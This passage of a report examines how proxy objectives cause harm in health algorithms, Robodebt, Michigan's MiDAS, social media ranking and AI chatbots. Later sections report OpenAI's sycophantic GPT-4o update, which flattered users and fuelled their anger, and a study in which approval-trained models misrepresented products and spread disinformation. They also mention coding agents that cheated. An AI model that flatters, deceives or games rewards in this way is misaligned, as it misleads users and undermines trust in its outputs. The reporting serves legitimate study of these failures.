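American law now covers some of these systems. A 2024 federal rule prohibits discrimination in the use of "patient care decision support tools". These include tools that assess patients' health or determine their eligibility for certain care, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools* explains that a hospital has to comply whether or not the tool's developer does. A court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but HHS, the federal health department, said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against racial discrimination. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* points out that many health-care tools fall outside the definition.

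Hospitals may also get less information about the tools they buy. Developers must currently supply detailed information about predictive tools in certified health software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). ASTP/ONC's federal proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would remove these "model card" requirements to reduce costs for developers and health-care providers. That could make it harder for a hospital to discover that a tool was trained on a label that doesn't match its purpose.

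California made the clearest change in the choice of label. DHCS's *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2025) describes an algorithm that the state's health-care department built for Medi-Cal, its public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The algorithm's ten models, five for adults and five for children, predict physical health crises, behavioural health crises, social problems such as unstable housing, and two kinds of underuse, in which patients don't get physical or behavioural care that they probably need. The algorithm could therefore flag a patient like Ben because he uses too little care. Unlike the algorithm in the 2019 study, the models use race as an input.

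DHCS aimed to put no more than about 10 percent of members in the high-risk tier. In tests on past data, the tier included 23 percent of the adults who went on to have one of the predicted outcomes, and about four in seven of the adults in the tier had one. If the tier held exactly a tenth of adults, then about a quarter of all adults had such an outcome, and a perfect predictor could have included only about 40 percent of them. DHCS also compared results by race, language, age and sex, and chose cut-offs that met its equity standard in all but one subgroup of adults and one of children.

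From 1 January 2027, health plans must use the tiers to decide whom to contact and how to plan their care, according to DHCS's *Submission Instructions for PHM Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering (RSST) Implementation Plans* (2026). The tests on past data therefore don't show whether the new labels improve anyone's health. The models are still trained on insurance claims, which DHCS's *RSST At-A-Glance* (2025) describes as at least three months old and sometimes incomplete. The underuse models are designed to identify patients who miss care despite a known health risk, so someone whose illness no doctor has recorded can still look healthy.

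## Inquiries into automated decisions about benefits and work

Most of the software behind the best-known failures in public benefits consisted of rule-executing systems, which applied the same fixed rules to every file. These systems did not search for the best fit to a label, as a cost predictor like the health-care algorithm does. If anything was optimising, it was an organisation trying to save money or catch fraud, and the software let that organisation apply a bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people.

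Inquiries have examined Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, more thoroughly than any other. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), Australia's highest form of public inquiry, made 57 recommendations. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of the automation as "a system of business rules", which would stay the same until a person changed them.

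### A year's income divided by 26

Australia pays income support by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. But the earnings figures that employers send the tax office can cover a whole financial year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how Robodebt handled this mismatch. The software spread a person's annual earnings evenly over 26 fortnights and compared each share with what the person had reported. If the share was larger, the department asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported, and demanded the money back if they did not.

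Suppose Mia earns A$26,000 between July and December, claims no benefits, and then loses her job. From January to June she earns nothing and lawfully receives A$500 a fortnight. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
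| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | A$50 |
| Debt raised | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the debt comes to A$5,850, and a 10 percent penalty raises it to A$6,435. Mia owes nothing.

These errors mostly overstate what people owe. People claim benefits in the fortnights when they earn little, so their average income over the year tends to exceed their income while claiming. Averaging also makes Mia look poorer than she was in the first half of the year, but she claimed nothing then, so this doesn't reduce her debt. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, warned about the practice in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking "they can't possibly have done that".

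If Mia's employer had given the exact dates of her job, the software would have spread her earnings over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers only had to state the financial year. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reproduces the Royal Commission's overview, describes several ways someone like Mia could end up with a debt. The letter might go to an old address. She might log on and correctly confirm that she had earned A$26,000 that year, without being warned that the department would average the figure. To avoid the debt, she might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months.

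Under the previous system, officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and contacted recipients and, if necessary, employers before raising a debt. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had been through the online system. Some of them did owe money, but the department could not tell from averaging which ones or how much.

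The software also had ordinary bugs that sometimes deleted declared earnings, or counted the same job twice because the employer's name appeared in two forms. Correcting these bugs would not have reduced Mia's debt.

### Debts as savings

ANAO's *Management of selected fraud prevention and compliance Budget measures*, a report by Australia's national audit office, explains how the government counted savings from such reviews. A saving arises when a review reduces or cancels someone's payment, or when the department raises a debt. On this definition, Mia's debt is a saving before she has paid anything. If she then pays it, the department has the cash as well, and nothing in the total separates her money from a genuine overpayment:

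recorded savings from debts = genuine overpayments + false debts

A measure that matched the scheme's stated purpose would leave out false debts, and one that took account of the harm would subtract them. The scheme's total included false debts unless people overturned them, so anything that made a challenge harder increased the total. A Senate committee identified this conflict of interest in 2017. The department had left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters to push people towards the website.

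The auditors examined seven anti-fraud measures, including Robodebt's first year. The department had received A$290.5 million for the seven and had promised A$2.1 billion of savings. It could not report how much debt it had recovered through most of them. It maintained that it had beaten its savings target by A$210 million. The auditors used largely the same data but a different method, and concluded that four of the seven measures had missed their targets.

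The Royal Commission found that decision-makers inside the department measured success by the number of reviews completed and the savings achieved. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a collection posted by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, includes the commission's finding that briefings to the minister in 2016 reported record numbers of reviews and left out the staff's concerns.

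The recorded savings were a poor measure even of the money saved. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, read out the Royal Commission's estimates that the scheme cost A$971.4 million to run and unwind and saved A$406.2 million, a net loss of A$565.2 million.

Albanese said the scheme had unlawfully raised A$1.76 billion in alleged debts against about 526,000 people. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled the unpaid debts. A first class action led to about A$112 million in further payments in 2022. The lawyers later appealed against that settlement, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new one worth another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action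 settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. Those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, almost twelve years after the mass mailing began.

### Legal advice and tribunal rulings

The Royal Commission's overview, as reprinted by the Tasmanian Times, records a long series of warnings. In late 2014, before the scheme existed, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A minute to ministers in February 2015 stated that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change.

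In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of the people contacted responded, and the department averaged the earnings of those who didn't. This was a warning that, at full scale, about 60 percent of reviews could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate. The department went ahead without a proper evaluation.

By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many debts that were demonstrably wrong, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had begun an inquiry. Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new legal opinion supporting averaging. When pressed, it also handed over the 2014 advice, with the untrue explanation that the scheme had since changed to meet the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman's report in April criticised many technical problems but accepted that the debts were accurate on the information available. Ministers then cited the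 report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

Meanwhile, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove what anyone had earned. The department followed the tribunal's directions in each case but kept averaging everyone else's income. It chose not to appeal to a higher tier of the tribunal, which could have given a clear ruling. The tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

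In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but nobody asked for a final version. The government conceded this only in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had reached the same conclusion and a recipient had taken her case to the Federal Court.

The Royal Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the scheme pursued them for debts. It found that such deaths may have led to reviews of individual cases but prompted no substantive review of the scheme.

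None of the warnings before the court case was an error signal by the definition used for the delivery router, because none changed how the system calculated the next debt. Warnings also reached people at Knight Capital who did not act on them, but Knight's staff had less than an hour of trading to understand the problem, while Australian officials had almost five years.

### Michigan's fraud findings

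Michigan's unemployment agency introduced its automated system, MiDAS, in October 2013. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, describes the financial pressure behind it. The agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor had found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had collected no fraud penalties for over three years. MiDAS was supposed to find fraud and bring in revenue, and until August 2015 it could decide by itself that a claimant had committed fraud and impose a penalty.

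The most often quoted error rate for MiDAS, 93 percent, comes from a state review of only some of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). The completed review gives a better estimate. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports on 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The state reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44 percent of the 22,589 that the computer had started and an investigator had then handled. In total, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70 percent.

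The difference between 85 and 44 percent suggests that investigators caught some errors, although the cases sent to them may have been stronger to begin with. They certainly missed others. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a progress report on the investigators' cases, attributes 72 percent of the reversals up to that point to the agency's familiar mistake of averaging wages over a whole quarter. A worker who earned $9,100 in seven weeks and then lost her job would seem to have earned $700 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the six for which she claimed benefits. A human reviewer who works from the same averaged figure will repeat the error.

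MiDAS differed from Robodebt in some ways. According to the state, most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. In those cases, the system correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly treated it as dishonesty. The state was reviewing its own conduct, so it had some reason to stress the overpayments. Carr's statement that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people may overstate the number, because in May 2017 the agency used the same figure for everyone whose case was under review, including people whose fraud findings it confirmed.

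The distinction between an overpayment and fraud mattered a great deal to the people affected. The agency took money from their wages and tax refunds, and some of those accused went bankrupt or lost their homes. Carr reports that when the accused challenged the findings, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence of fraud.

Michigan promised more than $20.8 million in refunds after its review. In a separate lawsuit, it said it would keep delaying collection while people appealed, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017). Another case, *Bauserman v. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in 2015 and ended in January 2024, when a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. The settlement, roughly $6,700 per person, was for damage that refunds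 had not repaired.

### A refused grant and a denied fault

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant applies the same kind of rule to applicants. The grant pays a small monthly sum to adults with almost no income, and the social security agency's software checks applicants against government databases and their bank accounts. If more than R624 arrives in an account in a month, the software treats the applicant as having too much income. A woman whose brother lends her R700 for a funeral could lose that month's grant. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria held that this vetting was unconstitutional, partly because it counted any deposit as income. The court also objected to the online-only application and to an appeal process that refused new evidence. The government appealed. A wrongful refusal, like a false debt, improves the budget figures, and it is even harder to notice because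 the agency sends no demand for payment.

The British Post Office's Horizon scandal often appears alongside these cases, but Horizon's fault was in its code rather than in its objective or formula. Horizon was an accounting system, built by Fujitsu, that recorded transactions in local branches using ordinary bookkeeping rules. Bugs made money seem to be missing, and the Post Office demanded that the people who ran the branches make up the difference. It prosecuted hundreds of them for theft or false accounting while insisting that the system was reliable. The High Court found in 2019 that bugs could have caused the shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash the convictions. As with Knight's router, the code needed correcting, but the Post Office also needed to be willing to admit that the code could be wrong.

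### Savings targets or known illegality

There are two common explanations for Robodebt. One is that the organisation had the wrong target because it rewarded savings and counted false debts as savings, which gave it no reason to look for false debts. The other is that officials knew the scheme was probably unlawful and hid this from the people who could have stopped it.

Whiteford (2021), in *Debt by design*, argues for the second. Public policy researchers mostly study failures in which projects ran late, cost too much or missed their aims, but he writes that Robodebt was "intentional, and not the result of mistakes in design or implementation". The law required the government to prove a debt, but the scheme required people to disprove it, and nobody who understood the system could have believed that the debts were valid.

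Later investigations mostly strengthened this view but also set limits on it. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people referred to it by the Royal Commission had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and it cleared the other four. A general manager had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and a senior official there had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It referred neither for prosecution because key admissions would be inadmissible in a criminal trial. Its task was to judge individual conduct, so clearing four people does not vindicate the scheme. Its findings also do not show that anyone set out to charge people who owed nothing, since an official could hide a legal problem while believing that most of the debts were real.

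One way to compare the explanations is to imagine changing one thing at a time. If officials had kept the savings target but told Cabinet about the 2014 advice, that alone might well have stopped the scheme. The government would have needed a law that retrospectively changed how much benefit people had been entitled to, and the Royal Commission thought such a law would certainly have met opposition in Parliament and outside it. If the department had instead subtracted false debts from its savings but still concealed the advice, it would have had to find those debts by checking people's actual earnings, and the scheme existed to avoid that expense.

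For Robodebt, the inquiries more strongly support concealment as the reason the scheme began and survived. The savings target explains why so many people had a motive to ignore its problems, and why the scheme seemed to be succeeding in 2016. In Michigan, the target and the rule may be enough to explain what happened. The state's reviews counted wrong decisions and did not investigate what officials had known.

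### Rights to contest a decision

If an organisation's own measures improve when it makes a mistake, the correction has to come from outside, usually through appeal rights. Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the United Kingdom's main data protection law, covers significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must tell people about such decisions, let them make representations, give them access to human intervention and allow them to contest the result. Parliament added the article in 2025, when it also relaxed an older rule that had allowed such decisions only in limited circumstances, so the law now relies more on people challenging decisions after they are made.

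That signal was weak in Michigan. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud findings from the MiDAS period, while 62,784 were never appealed, so only about one finding in fourteen was tested this way. One reason was that many people learned of the accusation too late to appeal. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that the agency did not properly notify the accused in 2014.

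Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions and gets 700 wrong. If 7 percent of the people affected by those errors appeal, and all of them win, the agency sees 49 reversals. A manager who divides reversals by decisions will report an error rate of about 5 percent. If the agency then corrects those 49 files and leaves the rule alone, the next 1,000 decisions will contain 700 more errors. Australia's department responded to its tribunal rulings in much the same way. A check of 100 decisions chosen at random would find about 70 errors, whether or not anyone had complained.

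An appeal body also has to accept evidence that would reveal the mistake. The South African applicant could not have won by explaining her brother's loan, because the appeal body refused new information. Article 22C covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so an agency can avoid the article's duties by meaningfully involving staff in each decision. Michigan's investigators took part in more than 22,000 fraud findings, and the state still reversed 44 percent of them.

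The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended measures that go beyond individual appeals. It said departments should explain in plain language how their automated decisions work and publish the rules, so that outside experts can find a flaw like averaging before a victim challenges it. It also said a public body should have the power to audit such systems. It recommended that tribunals publish first-tier rulings that involve significant points of law, and that the departments concerned tell senior officials about important ones. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some of them only in principle.

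## Field studies of systems that optimise engagement and approval

A social media user whose feed makes them angrier may not notice any harm, unlike someone who gets a false debt notice. If the user types a furious reply, the ranking software counts it as a success. Researchers can learn little about such harms from complaints, so they have to copy or alter people's feeds and measure the effects.

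### How a feed scores a post

A feed's ranking system predicts how likely a user is to take various actions on each available post, then combines the predictions:

score = sum of (weight of each action × predicted probability of that action)

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as reposting a tweet, replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Twitter published its weights the same spring. A like counted for 0.5, a repost for 1 and a reply for 13.5. The two negative weights were −74 for asking to see less of something or blocking its author, and −369 for reporting the tweet.

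The table applies these five weights to two imaginary posts, with made-up probabilities.

| | Insult aimed at a rival party | Guide to a local election |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a like | 2% | 10% |
| Chance of a repost | 1% | 2% |
| Chance of a reply | 3% | 0.5% |
| Chance of a request to see less | 0.1% | 0 |
| Chance of a report | 0.01% | 0 |
| Score | 0.314 | 0.138 |
| Readers who say they want such posts | 30% | 60% |

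The insult ranks first because people argue with it. The system does have an error signal, since a request to see less lowers a post's score. If about one reader in 300 made that request, instead of one in 1,000, the insult would rank below the guide. But a reader who hates the post and replies to it raises its score. The formula has no term for what readers think of the rival party's supporters afterwards, or for harm to people who never see the post.

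Weights chosen with good intentions can have the same effect. In 2018 Facebook announced that it would give more weight to comments and reactions, to bring people closer together. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found that posts about political opponents attracted particularly many of both, especially "angry" reactions, and suggested that the change may have helped promote hostile posts.

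### Engagement and stated preferences

Feeds might contain angry posts simply because people follow angry accounts. To separate this effect from the algorithm's, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants answered questions about all the tweets, mixed in random order. The table gives the difference between the algorithm's picks and the latest tweets, in standard deviations.

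| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. So for political tweets, the algorithm increased engagement while giving users less of what they said they wanted. For tweets in general, it served users slightly better than a chronological feed did, so engagement has some value as a proxy.

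What users say they want is also a proxy. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets per person by stated preference. This reduced anger and hostility, but almost entirely by removing tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. The share of political tweets attacking the other side hardly changed. But the pool was very small, and a platform could choose from many more civil posts by opponents.

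The study measured reactions to single tweets at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally. Platforms also don't rely purely on engagement. In the version published in 2025, Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many platforms already predict users' survey answers and use these predictions in ranking, though engagement still dominates.

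### The 2020 election experiments

People who feel worse about their political opponents just after reading a tweet may not feel that way for long. The largest tests of lasting effects took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election, in a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns both.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with more than 20,000 participants each on Facebook and Instagram. Some were moved to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on both. Their political knowledge and their hostility towards the other party did not change significantly.

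Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the idea of the echo chamber on 23,377 Facebook users. For the treated group, they cut the share of content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups from about 54 to 36 percent. None of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably, and the study could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. A third experiment, which removed reshared posts, also left attitudes unchanged, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

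Meta could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis. But Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, described the arrangement as "independence by permission", because Meta still controlled access to its systems. In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a letter to *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes around the election that reduced untrustworthy news in its standard feed. Guess and colleagues had therefore compared the chronological feed with a temporarily altered algorithm. This is a serious problem for applying the result to ordinary times, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

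A more basic limitation is that changing the feeds of a few thousand people can't show how ranking affects what everyone else writes. If politicians learn that insults reach more people, they may post more of them, and those posts will appear in chronological feeds too.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

An algorithm's effects may also persist after it is switched off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among the roughly one quarter who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm used X more, and their views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president.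 Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after switching back. This could explain why the Meta researchers found no effect when they removed the algorithm. However, Gauthier and colleagues didn't choose who started with which feed, so people who had opted for a chronological feed may react differently from those who had stayed with the default. Hostility between parties didn't change in either direction, so the study supports the claim that ranking can change opinions, but not that it polarises people.

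The strongest evidence on hostility comes from an experiment that *Science* published in 2025. Researchers usually need a platform's cooperation to test its feed, and CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes that platforms rarely give it. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) avoided the need for cooperation by using a browser extension that re-ordered people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic behaviour. These made up about a tenth of the average feed.

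For a week during the 2024 election campaign, the extension moved such posts down for some of the 1,256 participants and added more of them for others. Participants who saw fewer of these posts warmed towards the other party by 2.11 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100 (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), while those who saw more cooled by 2.48 degrees (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to at least three years of the trend in these feelings in the United States. Anger also shifted by about 5 points out of 100 while participants were using the feed, but not in the survey afterwards.

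Both confidence intervals come close to zero, and the final survey took place only a day after the experiment ended. Still, the two effects are in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts are the cause. Most participants said they had noticed no change, so they were less likely to be giving answers they thought the researchers wanted.

These results conflict less with the Facebook studies than they seem to. If ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the 0.12 limit in the study by Nyhan and colleagues equals 2.4 degrees, so that study could have missed an effect of 2.11 degrees. The interventions also differed, since Nyhan and colleagues reduced all content from like-minded sources, most of it unrelated to politics, whereas Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts.

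Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones, so the experiment doesn't establish that ranking for engagement causes the hostility. It also doesn't establish that platforms could remove hostile posts without losing engagement. Showing fewer of them had no statistically significant effect on engagement, but the repost rate was 0.46 percent instead of 0.74 percent, a difference that would matter to a company if it were real. In a commentary quoted in Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation*, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn against generalising, since "What is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok".

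### Facebook in Myanmar

The most serious accusation against engagement ranking concerns Myanmar, where no experiment tested its effects. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. The following year, a fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. The mission described the company's response as slow and ineffective. It also called for an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence, so it did not consider the size of that effect settled.

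Facebook commissioned its own assessment from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility and published it in November 2018. The assessment found that people had used the platform to incite offline violence, and Facebook agreed that it hadn't done enough to prevent this. The recommendations mainly concerned content rules, enforcement and work with local groups. Enforcement had been weak. Reuters reported that in early 2015 Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problematic posts, so a user's report of a threat might have had no effect.

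Amnesty International's 2022 report, *The Social Atrocity*, focused on ranking and concluded that Facebook's algorithms had proactively amplified anti-Rohingya content and that Meta had substantially contributed to abuses against the Rohingya. The report drew on interviews with refugees and internal company documents. In a 2016 document, Facebook researchers wrote that its recommendation systems "grow the problem" of extremism. In one from 2019, staff named optimising for engagement as a significant reason why hate speech flourished. According to a third, over 70 percent of the views of a video by Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk, came from Facebook suggesting it after a different video.

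The documents are good evidence that Facebook's systems spread hateful material and that some employees knew it, but weaker evidence about Myanmar in 2017, because the 2016 research covered German political groups and the 2019 comments were about the whole world. Nobody has published an estimate of how many people saw anti-Rohingya posts because of ranking. Many of the people who saw them had chosen to follow the sources. In August 2018 Facebook removed accounts and pages, many linked to the army, with almost 12 million followers in total. Some of the worst rumours in September 2017 spread as chain messages on Messenger, which has no ranked feed.

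The link between hateful posts and violence is also uncertain. In 2014 a false rape accusation that spread on Facebook helped to start riots in Mandalay in which two people died. This is fairly direct evidence that a post can lead to violence, but it doesn't show that the riots depended on how Facebook ranked posts. In 2017 soldiers acting under orders carried out much of the killing of Rohingya, after decades of official discrimination against them. Facebook may have made the campaign more popular and easier to carry out, but the evidence can't separate the effect of ranking from the effects of deliberate propaganda and weak moderation.

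### Verdicts on addictive design

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that a New Mexico verdict had gone against Meta the day before. In June the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

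MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the jury held Meta and Google liable for designing their services to be addictive. The jury therefore blamed the design itself, not just what other users had posted. But the design includes notifications and endless scrolling as well as ranking, and a verdict about one person does not establish what the ranking models were trained to maximise.

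Liability alone doesn't prove that executives knew about the harm, since a company can be liable for a risk it should have discovered. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) warns against celebrating the verdicts, yet accuses Meta of putting growth metrics ahead of users' safety for years. This accusation is a critic's judgement rather than a court finding.

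### A chatbot update that users liked

Chatbot developers also train their models on users' approval. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

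OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how a small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of 20 percent, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Training now pushes the model towards flattery, even though both signals work as before.

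Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to rely on the test results and the user trial. The trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because both measured approval, so a model that had learned to please people would be expected to do well on either.

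The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call" and said it would let testers' judgements block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

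OpenAI is describing its own mistake, but its account is believable partly because the company admits that staff overrode a warning. OpenAI didn't publish the weights or the results of training without the thumbs-up signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change came from that signal. The episode resembles the over-optimisation of reward models studied by Gao and colleagues, except that the proxy here was the approval of real users.

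### Competing for simulated audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competition for approval makes language models less honest. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people who chose between pairs of messages, and the models learned from the winning messages. In the version shown in the table, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked for harmful content in messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories.

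| Behaviour | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist language in election messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

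As with the coding agents that cheated, training overrode an explicit instruction to the models, in this case to stay truthful. One pitch called a watch case silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Harmful behaviour rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods.

The headline percentages make the effect sound larger than it is. El and Zou report a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation on social media, which is a rise from about 17 to 49 of Qwen's 1,024 posts. That is a clear increase, but the same training made Llama's posts more accurate. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose by 14 percent, or about three pitches. GPT-4o's counts for the untrained model varied by more than that when El and Zou repeated the check.

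El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of by biographies. Populism and misleading pitches increased again. But on average, election disinformation didn't change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The choice of simulated audience therefore affects what the models learn.

Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, close to the simulated audience's rate of about 55.9 percent. This supports using simulated customers to predict which pitch will win, but not how much deception a real market would tolerate, because the simulated customers only read the pitches. Someone who buys a silicone case and receives a plastic one can return it, and a seller who trained its model on returns as well as sales would penalise the false claim.

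## Tests of designs that make harm count as an error

A seller can train its model on returned goods only if it already knows that returns reveal false claims. For harms that nobody has thought to measure, researchers have tried to supply an error signal by changing the objective, making the system unsure of its objective, limiting how hard the system optimises, and checking it from outside.

### Penalties for side effects

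Nobody could list everything that an office robot might break, so a general penalty for side effects would be very useful. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. The idea is that destroying something valuable usually closes off many goals at once. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use this reward:

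AUP reward = R(s, a) − (λ ÷ n) × sum over n other goals of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could earn on goal i by taking action a now and pursuing only goal i afterwards. Qᵢ(s, nothing) is the same quantity if the agent does nothing for one step instead of taking action a.

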